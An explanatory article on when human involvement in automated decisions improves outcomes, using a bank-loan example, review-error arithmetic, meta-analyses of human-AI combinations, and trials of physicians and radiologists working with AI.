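# When human involvement in automated decisions improves outcomes and when it does not

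## What counts as human involvement in an automated decision?

An automated decision is one that software makes, or comes close to making, in place of a person. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, gives benefit claims, medical diagnosis, recruitment and credit approval as examples in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Organisations that automate such decisions often keep a person in the process because a law requires it or they expect the person to catch the software's mistakes. Whether the person improves the outcome depends heavily on what their job is.

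The common phrase "human in the loop" often leaves the person's job undescribed. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that people use it too loosely for it to provide any assurance. They would ask designers, among other things, whether the machine acts unless someone stops it or only when someone tells it to.

### One loan application, five arrangements

A bakery owner asks a bank for a loan to buy an oven. The bank's software uses her accounts and credit history to estimate an 8% probability that she will default (fail to repay). The bank refuses anyone whose estimated probability is above 5%. She has also just won a contract to supply a local school, which is not in the data. A loan officer who knows about the contract has contextual information, meaning relevant facts that are known to the person but unavailable to the machine.

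If the machine only advises, the loan officer sees the 8% next to the file but makes the decision, and can lend on the strength of the school contract. How much such decisions depend on the score varies. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, adopted a tool that scored suspects' risk of reoffending and left the decision on custody or rehabilitation to officers. According to the EDPS, officers frequently followed the score, which some researchers call "quasi-automation". Frequent agreement doesn't prove that officers deferred to the score, since a good score and a good officer would agree most of the time anyway, but it does mean that we can learn little about officers' actual influence from their formal power to decide.

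The bank could instead let the machine decide and have the officer approve each decision before the letter goes out. The officer then receives a finished refusal and either signs it or overrides it by replacing it with a different decision. Advice and approval both count as human in the loop in the strict sense, which requires a person to make or approve each decision before it takes effect. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare such a person to a gate, and add that an officer who clicks "approve" on everything is a necessary part of the process but does not oversee it. Approving the machine's output without examining it is called rubber-stamping.

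With a human on the loop, the system sends the refusal automatically while an officer watches and can step in. Baum and Laux call this person a switch. An influential scale of automation places "acts if the person approves" and "gives the person a limited time to veto" one step apart, but they lead to different results when the officer is away. A system that needs approval leaves the bakery owner waiting for an answer, while one with a veto window refuses her, because the machine's decision stands unless the officer acts in time.

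Selective automation leaves some cases to the machine and refers the rest to a person. The machine might approve everyone below 2%, refuse everyone above 20%, and send the rest, including the bakery owner, to an officer. The machine's decisions are final in the cases it keeps and the officer's are final in the cases it refers, so whoever sets the two cut-offs has a good deal of power. The machine must also be able to recognise hard cases and hand them over. The EDPS warns that a system can register high uncertainty and still carry on unless its designers built in an explicit handover.

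Some human involvement in automated decisions is common in finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) surveyed 118 firms, which reported that 55% of their uses of AI involved some automated decision-making. Of those uses, 24% could make a range of decisions alone but referred critical or ambiguous ones to a person. Only 2% of all uses were fully autonomous. These figures are two years old and have probably changed.

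The last possibility is an appeal. The machine's refusal takes effect, and a person hears the bakery owner's objection afterwards. That person makes the final decision, but only for applicants who appeal. Britain's large banks have run such a scheme for small-business loans since April 2011, and Nicholson (2014), in *Loosening the purse strings*, reports about 8,000 appeals with a success rate near 40%. Russel Griggs, the scheme's independent reviewer, told him that in over 90% of the successful appeals the borrower had provided better information. The bakery owner's school contract would be that kind of information. According to City AM's *Banks deemed open to lending*, only 2% of refused firms appealed, so out of every 1,000 refusals, about 20 firms appealed and 8 got some credit.

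Griggs's team also read files of firms that had not appealed, and he concluded that almost none of them had a case, so the low number of appeals might be harmless. That check seems weak, because if successful appeals mostly depended on information missing from the file, reading the files could not reveal which other firms had such information. Griggs also says the reviewers' colleagues made the original decisions, so the scheme is evidence about appeals and not about how often machines err.

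One system can mix these roles. Baum and Laux describe a car that prompts the driver to confirm each lane change, reroutes around traffic unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too quickly for anyone to intervene. So "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe a person's relation to a particular decision rather than to the whole car.

### Better than what?

To find out whether any of these arrangements helps, a researcher needs three measurements on the same task: the person alone (H), the machine alone (M), and both together (HM). Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, separate two tests that people often run together:

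- Augmentation: HM > H. The person with the machine does better than the person alone.
- Synergy: HM > max(H, M). The person with the machine does better than the better of the two working alone.

An experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, which Vaccaro and colleagues use as an illustration, shows how much the tests can differ. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake and, in a separate task, classified pictures of birds. The machine was 73% accurate on both tasks.

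| Task | Person alone | Machine alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On the bird task, the human-AI combination passes both the augmentation and synergy tests. On hotel reviews, it passes the augmentation test because it is 14 points more accurate than people alone, but it fails the synergy test because it is 4 points less accurate than the AI alone. Anyone who cared only about accuracy should therefore have used the AI alone for the reviews. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) find in *AutoAnalysis* that, on average, people paired with generative AI systems also achieve augmentation but not synergy.

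The right test depends on the available alternatives. If a law or an ethical objection rules out using the machine alone, the realistic comparison is with the person alone, and augmentation is worth having. If the machine alone is an option, comparing the combination only with the unaided person can make it look better than it should. A bank that has already automated its lending and is considering adding a reviewer needs another comparison, between the machine with a reviewer and the machine alone.

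### What the machine's number means

Percentages like those in the table come from marking each answer right or wrong. The bank's software gives a probability instead, and no single outcome can show that a prediction of 8% was wrong. Over many cases, one can check whether the predictions are calibrated, meaning that about 8% of the applicants given a score of 8% default, and likewise for every other score s: P(default | score = s) = s. Calibration alone doesn't make a prediction useful. If 6% of all applicants default, a machine that gives everybody 6% is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions don't help the bank distinguish good borrowers from bad ones.

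Calibration lets the bank use the predicted probability of default to calculate expected profit. Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank £500 and a default loses it £9,500. At default probability p, the expected profit is (1 − p) × £500 − p × £9,500, which is positive only when p is below 5%, so the bank sets its cut-off there. At 8%, the bakery loan loses £300 on average. If the machine's estimates were too high and the true default rate for applicants like her were 4%, the same loan would make £100 on average, and the bank would be unknowingly turning away profitable loans.

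The machine can make two kinds of error when it predicts default. A false positive is an applicant it marks as a defaulter who would have repaid, and a false negative is an applicant it passes who then defaults. Lowering the cut-off produces more false positives and fewer false negatives. The bank discovers false negatives when the payments stop, but it never learns which refusals were false positives, because refused applicants have no loan to repay. A false positive can still be the right decision for the bank. If 100 applicants each have a true default risk of 8%, about 92 would repay, but at these prices the bank is still right to refuse all 100.

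### The arithmetic of review

Now put a reviewer behind the machine. The machine errs in a share e of its decisions. The reviewer catches and corrects a share c of those errors, and wrongly reverses a share f of the decisions that were correct. After review the error rate is e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f, which is lower than e only if

e·c > (1 − e)·f

The left side is the errors that the reviewer removes and the right side is the errors that the reviewer adds. Take 10,000 decisions and a reviewer who looks excellent on paper, with c = 70% and f = 1%:

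| | Machine errs in 10% of cases | Machine errs in 0.1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 1,000 | 10 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 700 | 7 |
| Correct decisions the reviewer reverses | 90 | about 100 |
| Errors after review | 390 | about 103 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both columns. With the weaker machine, 700 of the reviewer's 790 overrides are right. With the stronger one, only 7 of about 107 are right, because the machine makes very few errors and the reviewer wrongly reverses some of its 9,990 correct decisions. Review breaks even when the machine's error rate is e = f/(c + f), here about 1.4%, where c is the share of errors the reviewer catches and f is the share of correct decisions the reviewer wrongly reverses. For review to help at an error rate of 0.1%, the reviewer would have to wrongly reverse fewer than about 7 in every 10,000 correct decisions.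 The calculation holds c and f fixed as the machine improves, which favors review if people pay less attention to a machine that is nearly always right.

The two rates also tend to move together. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat the reviewer's job as signal detection, a framework from psychology that separates how well someone tells signal from noise and how readily they report a signal. Telling an officer to be more suspicious raises both c and f. Improving one rate without worsening the other requires the officer to get better at telling signal from noise. Gaube, Langer, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, list badly designed interfaces, too little time, lapses of attention and gaps in training as obstacles to noticing the relevant cues.

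A reviewer can catch many errors without improving accuracy. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models did the reviewing. A model that checked its own answers detected more errors than any other reviewer, but it also rejected 35% of the correct answers, and accuracy did not improve significantly. These wrong rejections did little damage only because the model, when told to revise, usually gave the same correct answer again (in 15 of 18 cases). If it had changed those answers every time, accuracy would have fallen below the level without review. A reviewer from a different model family detected fewer errors but produced the only significant gain in accuracy. The numbers are small and the reviewers were not human, but the effect of human review also depends on both how many errors it corrects and how many correct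 answers it makes wrong.

So far every error has counted the same. If correcting an error saves A and a wrong reversal costs B, review lowers the total loss only if e·c·A > (1 − e)·f·B, and this can reverse both conclusions in the table. Suppose the 10,000 decisions are all approvals. Each machine error is then a default that costs £9,500, and each wrong reversal turns away a good customer worth £500. At an error rate of 0.1%, the 7 corrections save £66,500 and the 100 or so wrong reversals cost about £50,000, so review saves about £16,500 even though it increases the number of errors tenfold. Suppose instead that the decisions are all refusals and one in ten is wrong. Each machine error now costs £500 and each wrong reversal costs £9,500. The officer approves 700 good customers worth £350,000 but also 90 defaulters who cost £855,000, so review loses £505,000 even though it cuts the number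 of errors by more than half.

The approvals example still leaves out the cost of the reviewer's time. Its net gain is about £1.65 per file, which is less than it costs to have an officer read one. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule that includes this cost for software that reads fields off financial documents. Let q be the probability that the machine has read a field correctly, r the error rate that remains after review, k the cost of a review and L the loss from an error. Review is worth it only if q < 1 − r − k/L. Because this threshold depends on L, using the same one for every field would be wrong for most of them. If a review costs £1 and leaves 2% of fields wrong, a field where a mistake costs £100 is worth reviewing whenever the machine's confidence is below 97% (assuming that confidence is calibrated). The threshold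 drops to 78% where a mistake costs £5, and review is never worth it where a mistake costs £1.

The tradeoff between checking and missing errors can be measured in time instead of money. For a test of AI reviewers, *Counting the Bandages* (2026) counted each look-up as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. Checking all nine lines of a statement takes 27 minutes, so a full check saves time on average only if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of the drafts contain an error. *Queue & AI* (2026) also includes the delay for people waiting. Each minute an officer spends on one file delays every file behind it, so the scarcer the officer's time, the higher the risk needed to justify opening a file.

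Fairness and accountability are harder to include in these calculations. Two officers can leave the same number of errors but affect quite different applicants, for instance if one wrongly reverses approvals mostly for people with foreign names. The EDPS considers oversight effective when it prevents harm and promotes fairness, accountability and better decisions. The bakery owner may also want somebody at the bank who can explain the refusal and has the authority to change it, even if that officer may be no more accurate than the machine.

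## Does a person working with a machine do better than either alone?

Psychologists were comparing expert judgement with statistical formulas long before machine learning. Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about 20 such comparisons, on questions like which parolees would reoffend, and the formulas did at least as well as the experts in nearly all of them. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies from medicine and psychology. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and experts were clearly ahead in only 8 studies. But both works mainly compared the expert with the formula (H against M), and a formula that beats an expert might still do better with the expert's help.

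### What 106 experiments found

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, the source of the augmentation and synergy tests, was the first large attempt to measure how well people and machines perform together. They looked for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that had measured the performance of the person alone, the machine alone and both together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. These contained 106 experiments, many with several conditions, which gave 370 comparisons.

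The experiments used different scales, so each result was converted to Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Comparison | Number of comparisons | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both together against the person alone (augmentation) | 370 | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
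| Both together against the better of the two (synergy) | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Both together against the machine alone | 370 | +0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |
| Synergy in decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Synergy in creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Synergy where the person is better alone | 121 | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Synergy where the machine is better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

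If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.64 puts the average person with a machine ahead of about 74% of people without one. That may be somewhat too high, since there were signs of publication bias in favour of augmentation, though none was found for synergy. Because the synergy result was negative, someone who cared only about the measured outcome would, on average, have done better to find out whether people or the machine were better at the task and use only the better one.

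On average, the combination did slightly better than the machine alone, although the interval includes zero. This is the comparison that matters to a bank that has already automated its lending. The result depended on whether the person or the machine was better alone. The combination beat the machine by 2.20 when the person was better, but fell short of it by 0.53 when the machine was.

Decision tasks asked people to choose among set options or give a number, as in spotting deepfakes, forecasting demand or diagnosing a patient. Creation tasks asked for something open-ended, such as a summary or an image. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), the press release for the study, says people and machines together are often better than either alone on many creative tasks. The evidence for that is thin, because the average gain comes from only 34 comparisons and is not distinguishable from zero. The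 data do support the weaker claim that creation tasks went better than decision tasks.

Results also vary a lot among decision tasks. Synergy averaged −0.53 where the answer was yes or no and −0.81 where it was a number, but +0.11 (indistinguishable from zero) where people chose among several categories. A loan decision is a yes-or-no answer that rests on a number, so it resembles the tasks with the largest losses. But the type of answer may not be the cause of these differences. The combination also beat the machine alone by much more in the tasks with several categories, which suggests that the machines were weaker there.

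### Why it matters who is better alone

The hotel-review and bird-picture experiment fits this split. People working with the machine did better than either alone only on the bird pictures, where people alone beat the machine. The researchers used the same interface and pool of participants for both tasks, so those can't explain the difference. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine, but their data can't test this.

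Some arithmetic makes the pattern less mysterious. Take a yes-or-no task, and suppose the person never abandons an answer that the machine shares. Let a be the share of cases that both get right, d the share on which they disagree, and q the share of those disagreements that the person settles correctly. Then:

HM = a + d·q

The better party alone scores a + d·b, where b is the share of disagreements in which it is right. Synergy therefore requires q > b.

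A person who is better than the machine can match their own solo score by ignoring the machine, and improves on that score by deferring to it in roughly the right places. If the machine is better, a person who ignores it gets only their own lower score. The only simple rule that matches the machine's score is to defer every time, and then the person contributes nothing.

The share of disagreements that the person must settle correctly also rises as the machine improves. Suppose a 75% accurate person works with a 95% accurate machine and their errors are independent. The machine is then right in 86% of their disagreements, so the person must settle more than 86% of them correctly to improve on the machine alone. For the hotel reviews, the same assumption gives b = 69%, and the combined score implies that participants settled about 60% correctly, which is better than chance but worse than always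 following the machine.

### How much weight the average can bear

In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) went back through all 74 studies and coded details that the meta-analysis had left out. In only 2 of the 370 comparisons did the machine act unless the person vetoed it, and every experiment took place in a laboratory or online. So the meta-analysis is good evidence about advice but gives almost no evidence about a person on the loop or about appeals.

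Other arrangements might do better. Only three experiments fixed a division of labour in advance, one of them through selective automation, and their average synergy was +0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87. In another of the three, physical therapists gave feedback on a machine's analysis of each patient, and the machine then made the assessment. Its assessments were 93% accurate, against 87% for the machine without the therapists and 75% for the therapists alone. This reverses the usual design, in which the machine supplies information and the person decides. One experiment is weak evidence, but it's odd that so few researchers have tried this.

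The results also varied widely. I², a standard measure of heterogeneity, was 97.7%, which means that nearly all the variation reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. The estimated standard deviation of the true effects is about 1.1, nearly five times the size of the average effect. In 140 of 315 comparisons on decision tasks scored by accuracy, the combination beat both the person and the machine working alone. A firm therefore can't infer from the average whether its own reviewers help and would have to measure it.

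Two popular remedies, explaining the machine's output and showing its confidence, made no measurable difference to synergy. Average synergy was −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without them. It was slightly better with confidence shown (−0.12) than without (−0.29), but the difference was not statistically significant.

The machines in these experiments are old by now, and in 65 comparisons the researchers made up the machine's output. Average synergy rose with the year of publication, from −0.56 in 2020 to +0.11 in 2023, but I² and the other splits give reason to doubt that this means the problem is going away. The combination's gain over the person hardly changed between 2020 and 2022 (0.64 and 0.58), while its gain over the machine rose from −0.21 to +0.82. We would expect this pattern if later experiments happened to use tasks on which machines were weaker.

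An anonymous referee of an early draft, whose comments appear in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, raised a more basic objection. The referee argued that people insist on human involvement in bail decisions or radiology because they worry about rare and severe errors, which average performance doesn't capture. The published paper largely accepts this point and recommends measures that weight errors by how serious they are. The objection is a good argument against relying on average performance, and the loan example showed that a reviewer can add errors and still save money. But it gives no evidence that people catch the rare errors. These experiments could hardly provide any, since participants typically answered about 30 questions, far too few to include many one-in-a-thousand errors.

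### Feedback and learning

Berger and colleagues think the experiments gave people little chance to learn when they could rely on the machine. The typical participant did one session without practice and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies, supplying 98 of the 370 comparisons, told participants the correct answers during the main task. The reanalysis uses a Bayesian model to compare average synergy in those studies with average synergy in the rest. The ranges in brackets are 95% credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals.

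| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Comparisons with explanations | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

Across all comparisons, the evidence that feedback matters is weak, with an estimated difference of 0.34 and an interval that just includes zero. When the machine's output came with an explanation, the difference is 0.60 and the evidence is much stronger, with a Bayes factor of 21 (roughly, the data are 21 times as probable if feedback makes a difference as if it doesn't). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. The proposed interpretation is that explanations help when people can check them against the actual outcomes, and otherwise mostly make the machine more persuasive.

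This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so those that provided it may differ from the rest in other ways, though the direction of the effect stayed the same when the authors controlled for other study features one at a time. Only 24 comparisons had the favourable combination of explanations and feedback, and the interval for their effect includes zero. The two teams also counted comparisons with explanations differently, with 172 in the reanalysis and 142 in the original.

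In three datasets that recorded each answer, Berger and colleagues found that participants moved towards the better-performing machine over time when they had useful signals. This would raise their scores, but a person who learns to copy a better machine will only match it. To do better than the machine, they would have to learn which cases it gets wrong.

Feedback is also harder to arrange at work than in an experiment. A loan officer may wait years to see whether a borrower repays, and gets no feedback on refusals.

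### Physicians with language models

Large language models, which read and write ordinary text, barely feature in the 2020–2023 experiments. An early trial with physicians suggested that they might make the problem worse. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through written cases with either their usual reference tools or those tools plus GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Each physician had an hour for up to six cases, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, and graders marked their reasoning as well as the final diagnosis.

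Access to GPT-4 raised physicians' scores by only 2 percentage points (confidence interval −4 to 8), so the trial did not establish even that physicians do better with GPT-4 than without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points above the physicians without it, but this comparison was exploratory and its interval runs from 2 to 30 points. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the interval for access rules out a large benefit but not a modest one, and that the trial did not test any of the proposed explanations, such as poor prompting or doctors dismissing correct suggestions.

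The same group got a better result when the task was to decide how to treat and manage a patient rather than diagnose one (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*). *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that in this study of 92 physicians, GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case.

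The diagnostic trial may have failed because nobody had designed a way for doctors and the model to work together. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested this with 70 clinicians, using the same kind of cases and marking scheme. They set up a version of GPT-4 to assess each case, compare its assessment with the clinician's, and summarise where the two agreed and disagreed. One group saw the model's opinion first, while the other gave their own answer before seeing it. Both groups scored well above clinicians with conventional tools, and neither differed significantly from the model alone.

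That is a clear improvement on 2024, with some qualifications. The trial had no separate control group, so the score for unaided clinicians comes from the first answers of the group that consulted the model second. The score for the model alone is based on 30 responses, and the paper gives it as 90% in the abstract and 87% in the results. The researchers had instructed the model to analyse each case before considering the clinician's view, but judging by the transcripts, it sometimes seems to have relied on that view anyway. This matters because a model that repeats the clinician's view removes disagreements that could improve the combined result.

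In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians 16 multiple-choice dermatology questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with the medical texts it cited, and could change their own answer. They changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

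The published counts imply that the model was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%). In 219 decisions, only one of the two, physician or model, was right at first, and in 171 of these it was the model (b = 78%). The physicians ended up with the right answer in 141 of the 219 (q = 64%). Because q was well below b, physicians using the model were right less often than the model alone.

| Study | Physicians alone | Model alone | Physicians with the model |
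|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 87% or 90% | 85% (model first), 82% (physician first) |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.6% |

The scores are not comparable between studies, because the first two graded written reasoning and the third counted correct answers. Within each study, though, physicians who used the model closed some of its lead. They closed about a tenth of it in the 2024 trial, between about half and four fifths in the 2025 one, and about 70% in the 2026 one. Physicians in the two later studies gained much more from the models, but physicians did not outscore the model in any of the three.

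The citations are a reason to be cautious about the gain. When the model was right and the physician wrong, physicians adopted its answer 77% of the time if they thought a cited text supported it, and 34% if they didn't. When the model was wrong and the physician right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought the model's answer lacked support, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought it had support. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not control which answers looked well supported. Part of the overall improvement could also come from thinking about each question twice, because every physician answered unaided first.

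The largest recent gain comes from rare diseases, where unaided doctors do badly. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, randomly assigned physicians from 28 hospitals to use internet search alone or search plus a specialised model. Among the 76 who finished, those with search alone diagnosed 28% of cases correctly, and those who also had the model diagnosed 49%. Because the study had a proper control group, this is strong evidence that the model improved physicians' diagnoses. However, physicians with the model reported high confidence in 66% of their wrong diagnoses, compared with 27% for those with search alone. Doctors who are confident in a wrong diagnosis may be less likely to order another test or ask a colleague.

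Evidence beyond physicians points the same way. In their October 2026 update for generative AI, Vaccaro and colleagues put augmentation at 0.53 across 1,955 comparisons and synergy at −0.35 across 171. The synergy estimate is lower than the −0.23 of 2024, though the intervals overlap too much to conclude that combinations have become worse. It does count against the hope that the upward trend from 2020 to 2023 would continue until synergy became positive. Fewer than one in ten of these comparisons included the AI working alone, so most of this research can show that people do better with AI, but not whether adding a person improves on the AI's own performance.

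The pattern has held for newer systems, at least in experiments where the person and the machine work from the same material. In the physician studies that compared all three, the doctor and the machine read the same written case or exam question, and the doctor had no patient to examine or family to talk to. These studies therefore leave out contextual information, which is the main thing a loan officer could contribute to the bakery owner's application. If the bank's software beats its officers on the same file, these results suggest that letting the officers make the final decision will usually reduce accuracy, unless they know something the file doesn't contain, such as the school contract.

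## Why do experts often gain nothing from a machine's advice?

A loan officer who sees the machine's score can always ignore it. If she knew exactly how much the score added to what she already knew, she would use it where it helped and disregard it elsewhere, so her decisions could not get worse on average. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, put this in a formula. Let v(H) be the largest reduction in expected loss that the person can get from their own information H, and v(H, A) the largest they can get from H and the machine's output A together. The advice is then worth

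v(A | H) = v(H, A) − v(H) ≥ 0

The value v(A | H) can't be negative, because someone who has both H and A can still use any rule that relies on H alone. Economists call a person who gets this full value a Bayesian, after Bayes's rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence. A Bayesian will still sometimes follow bad advice, because v(A | H) is an average. It also leaves out the time spent reading the advice. Real people get v(A | H) minus whatever they lose by using the advice badly. If that loss is greater than v(A | H), they would do better without the advice.

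So if experts gain nothing from a machine's advice, either the machine had nothing to add or they misused it.

### The radiology experiment

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tried to tell these explanations apart. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 image classifier trained on about 224,000 X-rays. It uses only the image to give a probability for each of several conditions. It is old by current standards, which matters for how it compares with radiologists, but probably less for how radiologists combine its predictions with their own views.

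In the four conditions, the radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and lab results), or with both. The history is contextual information because the AI never had it. For example, a cloudy patch could be fluid, pus or blood, and a persistent cough makes pus from pneumonia more likely.

Most of the radiologists (159) read a different set of 15 patients in each condition, so their readings can't show how advice changes a radiologist's view of a given patient. To measure that, 33 others read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient, and the remaining 35 read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it.

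Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so five experienced chest specialists read every case with the X-ray and the patient's history. The researchers counted a condition as present if the specialists' average probability was above 50%. "Accuracy" here means agreement with that panel. The main results cover two broad findings, airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

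The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, as measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The AI's AUC was 0.85, and the best statistical combination of the AI and a radiologist reached 0.88, so using both could improve accuracy. The 78% figure depends on using the panel's judgment as the standard. If the standard is instead the average view of the other participants, the AI beats only 43% to 48% of the radiologists. The best combination still beats 63% to 65% of them, so the radiologists could have gained from the AI under either standard.

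Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' own probabilities about 18% closer to the AI's, so they were not ignoring it. But their average accuracy did not improve significantly, and they took about 4% longer. The clinical history reduced their average distance from the panel's verdict by 4%, a small effect that shows the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked.

The average effect was zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Seeing the AI's probability made radiologists more accurate when it was close to zero, but less accurate when it was in the middle of the scale. High probabilities were too rare to say much about. The uncertain predictions could not have made a Bayesian worse off, or a radiologist who ignored them.

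### How much weight the radiologists gave the AI

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues used a model of belief updating from the economist David Grether. It works with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't, so 25% is odds of 1 to 3. In logarithms, the model is

log(odds with the AI) = w<sub>M</sub> × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + w<sub>H</sub> × log(odds without the AI)

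The strength of the evidence is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable this AI prediction is if the patient has the condition than if they don't. The weight w<sub>M</sub> measures how fully the radiologist uses the AI's evidence, and w<sub>H</sub> measures how fully they use their own. A Bayesian radiologist gives both a weight of 1 and counts only what the AI adds to their own information.

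In this model, a person shows automation bias if w<sub>M</sub> is larger than w<sub>H</sub>, and automation neglect if w<sub>M</sub> is smaller. When w<sub>H</sub> is close to 1, bias means giving the machine more weight than its accuracy justifies, and neglect means giving it less.

The best-fitting version gives the AI's evidence a weight of w<sub>M</sub> = 0.26 and the radiologist's own view a weight of w<sub>H</sub> = 0.88. This is severe automation neglect, because AI evidence that should have multiplied the odds by 10 multiplied them by only about 1.8, whereas a radiologist's own view of 90% still counted as about 87%.

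But automation neglect alone can't explain why the advice did harm. Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of pneumonia at 25%, and the AI supplies new evidence that should double the odds. The correct answer is now 40%, but if she gives the AI a weight of 0.26, she only reaches 29%. If the cut-off for ordering more tests is between 25% and 29%, she correctly changes her decision. If it is between 29% and 40%, she makes the same mistake she would have made without the AI. Wherever the cut-off is, she does at least as well as before, because she moves in the right direction and stops short of the correct answer. Agarwal and colleagues prove this for the case where w<sub>H</sub> is exactly 1, which is nearly true of these radiologists.

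### Counting the same X-ray twice

A radiologist and the AI look at the same X-ray, so she has already taken into account part of what the AI reports. Agarwal and colleagues call it signal-dependence neglect when someone treats the two opinions as if they came from separate evidence.

Suppose 20% of the patients sent for an X-ray have pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 4. The radiologist sees a shadow that she believes is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it, so her odds rise to 1 to 1. The history mentions no cough or fever, which is a third as common in patients with pneumonia, so her odds fall to 1 to 3, or 25%. Suppose also that the AI has only the X-ray but has extracted all the diagnostic information in it. The radiologist should then divide the AI's odds by three to account for the history.

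If the AI gives 50%, this comes to 25%, which was already her own estimate. The AI's prediction matches her reading of the shadow, so she should not change her mind. But if she treats the prediction as separate evidence, she counts the shadow twice. A 50% chance means odds four times the usual, so she multiplies her own odds by four and arrives at 57%.

| AI's prediction | Her view before | Correct view after | Counting the shadow twice | The same, with a weight of 0.26 on the AI |
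|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 57% | 32% |
| 33% | 25% | 14% | 40% | 29% |
| 5% | 25% | 2% | 7% | 18% |

The middle row shows why uncertain predictions are dangerous. A prediction of 33% is above the usual 20%, so on its own it looks like evidence for pneumonia, and she raises her estimate. She should lower it, because the prediction means the shadow is less suspicious than she thought. Giving the AI less weight makes her error smaller, but she still adjusts in the wrong direction. A prediction of 5% should lower her estimate whether or not she allows for the overlap, so the advice helps her.

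The median radiologist in the experiment acted as if a missed case were twice as bad as a false alarm, which puts the cut-off for follow-up at about 33%. The radiologist in the example would wrongly order a follow-up in both of the first two rows if she gave the AI full weight, but in neither if she gave it a weight of 0.26. So automation neglect gives some protection against double counting, and training radiologists to trust the AI more without teaching them to allow for the overlap could make some of their decisions worse.

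The real radiologists behaved like the one in the example. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, their average probability went up, whereas a Bayesian's would have gone down. Agarwal and colleagues compared three versions of the model, and the one in which radiologists treat the AI's evidence as fully separate fitted much better than the two that allow for overlap. They also sorted the readings by what double counting should do in each:

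| What double counting would do | Share of readings | Observed change in error with the AI | Predicted change for a Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in the right direction, but not too far | 25% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Move in the right direction, perhaps too far | 52% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Move in the wrong direction | 23% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

Error, the average distance from the panel's verdict on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.22 overall. The three observed changes, weighted by their shares, almost exactly cancel. The Bayesian's predicted changes add up to an improvement of nearly 0.08, about a third of the error.

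This is good evidence for double counting, but it comes from a single experiment, and the researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis. The table also groups readings by the radiologist's assessment without the AI and then uses that same assessment as the baseline for comparison, so ordinary fluctuation between two readings could produce some of the pattern. The evidence that uncertain predictions do harm doesn't have this problem, because the harm shows up when the readings are sorted by the AI's prediction alone.

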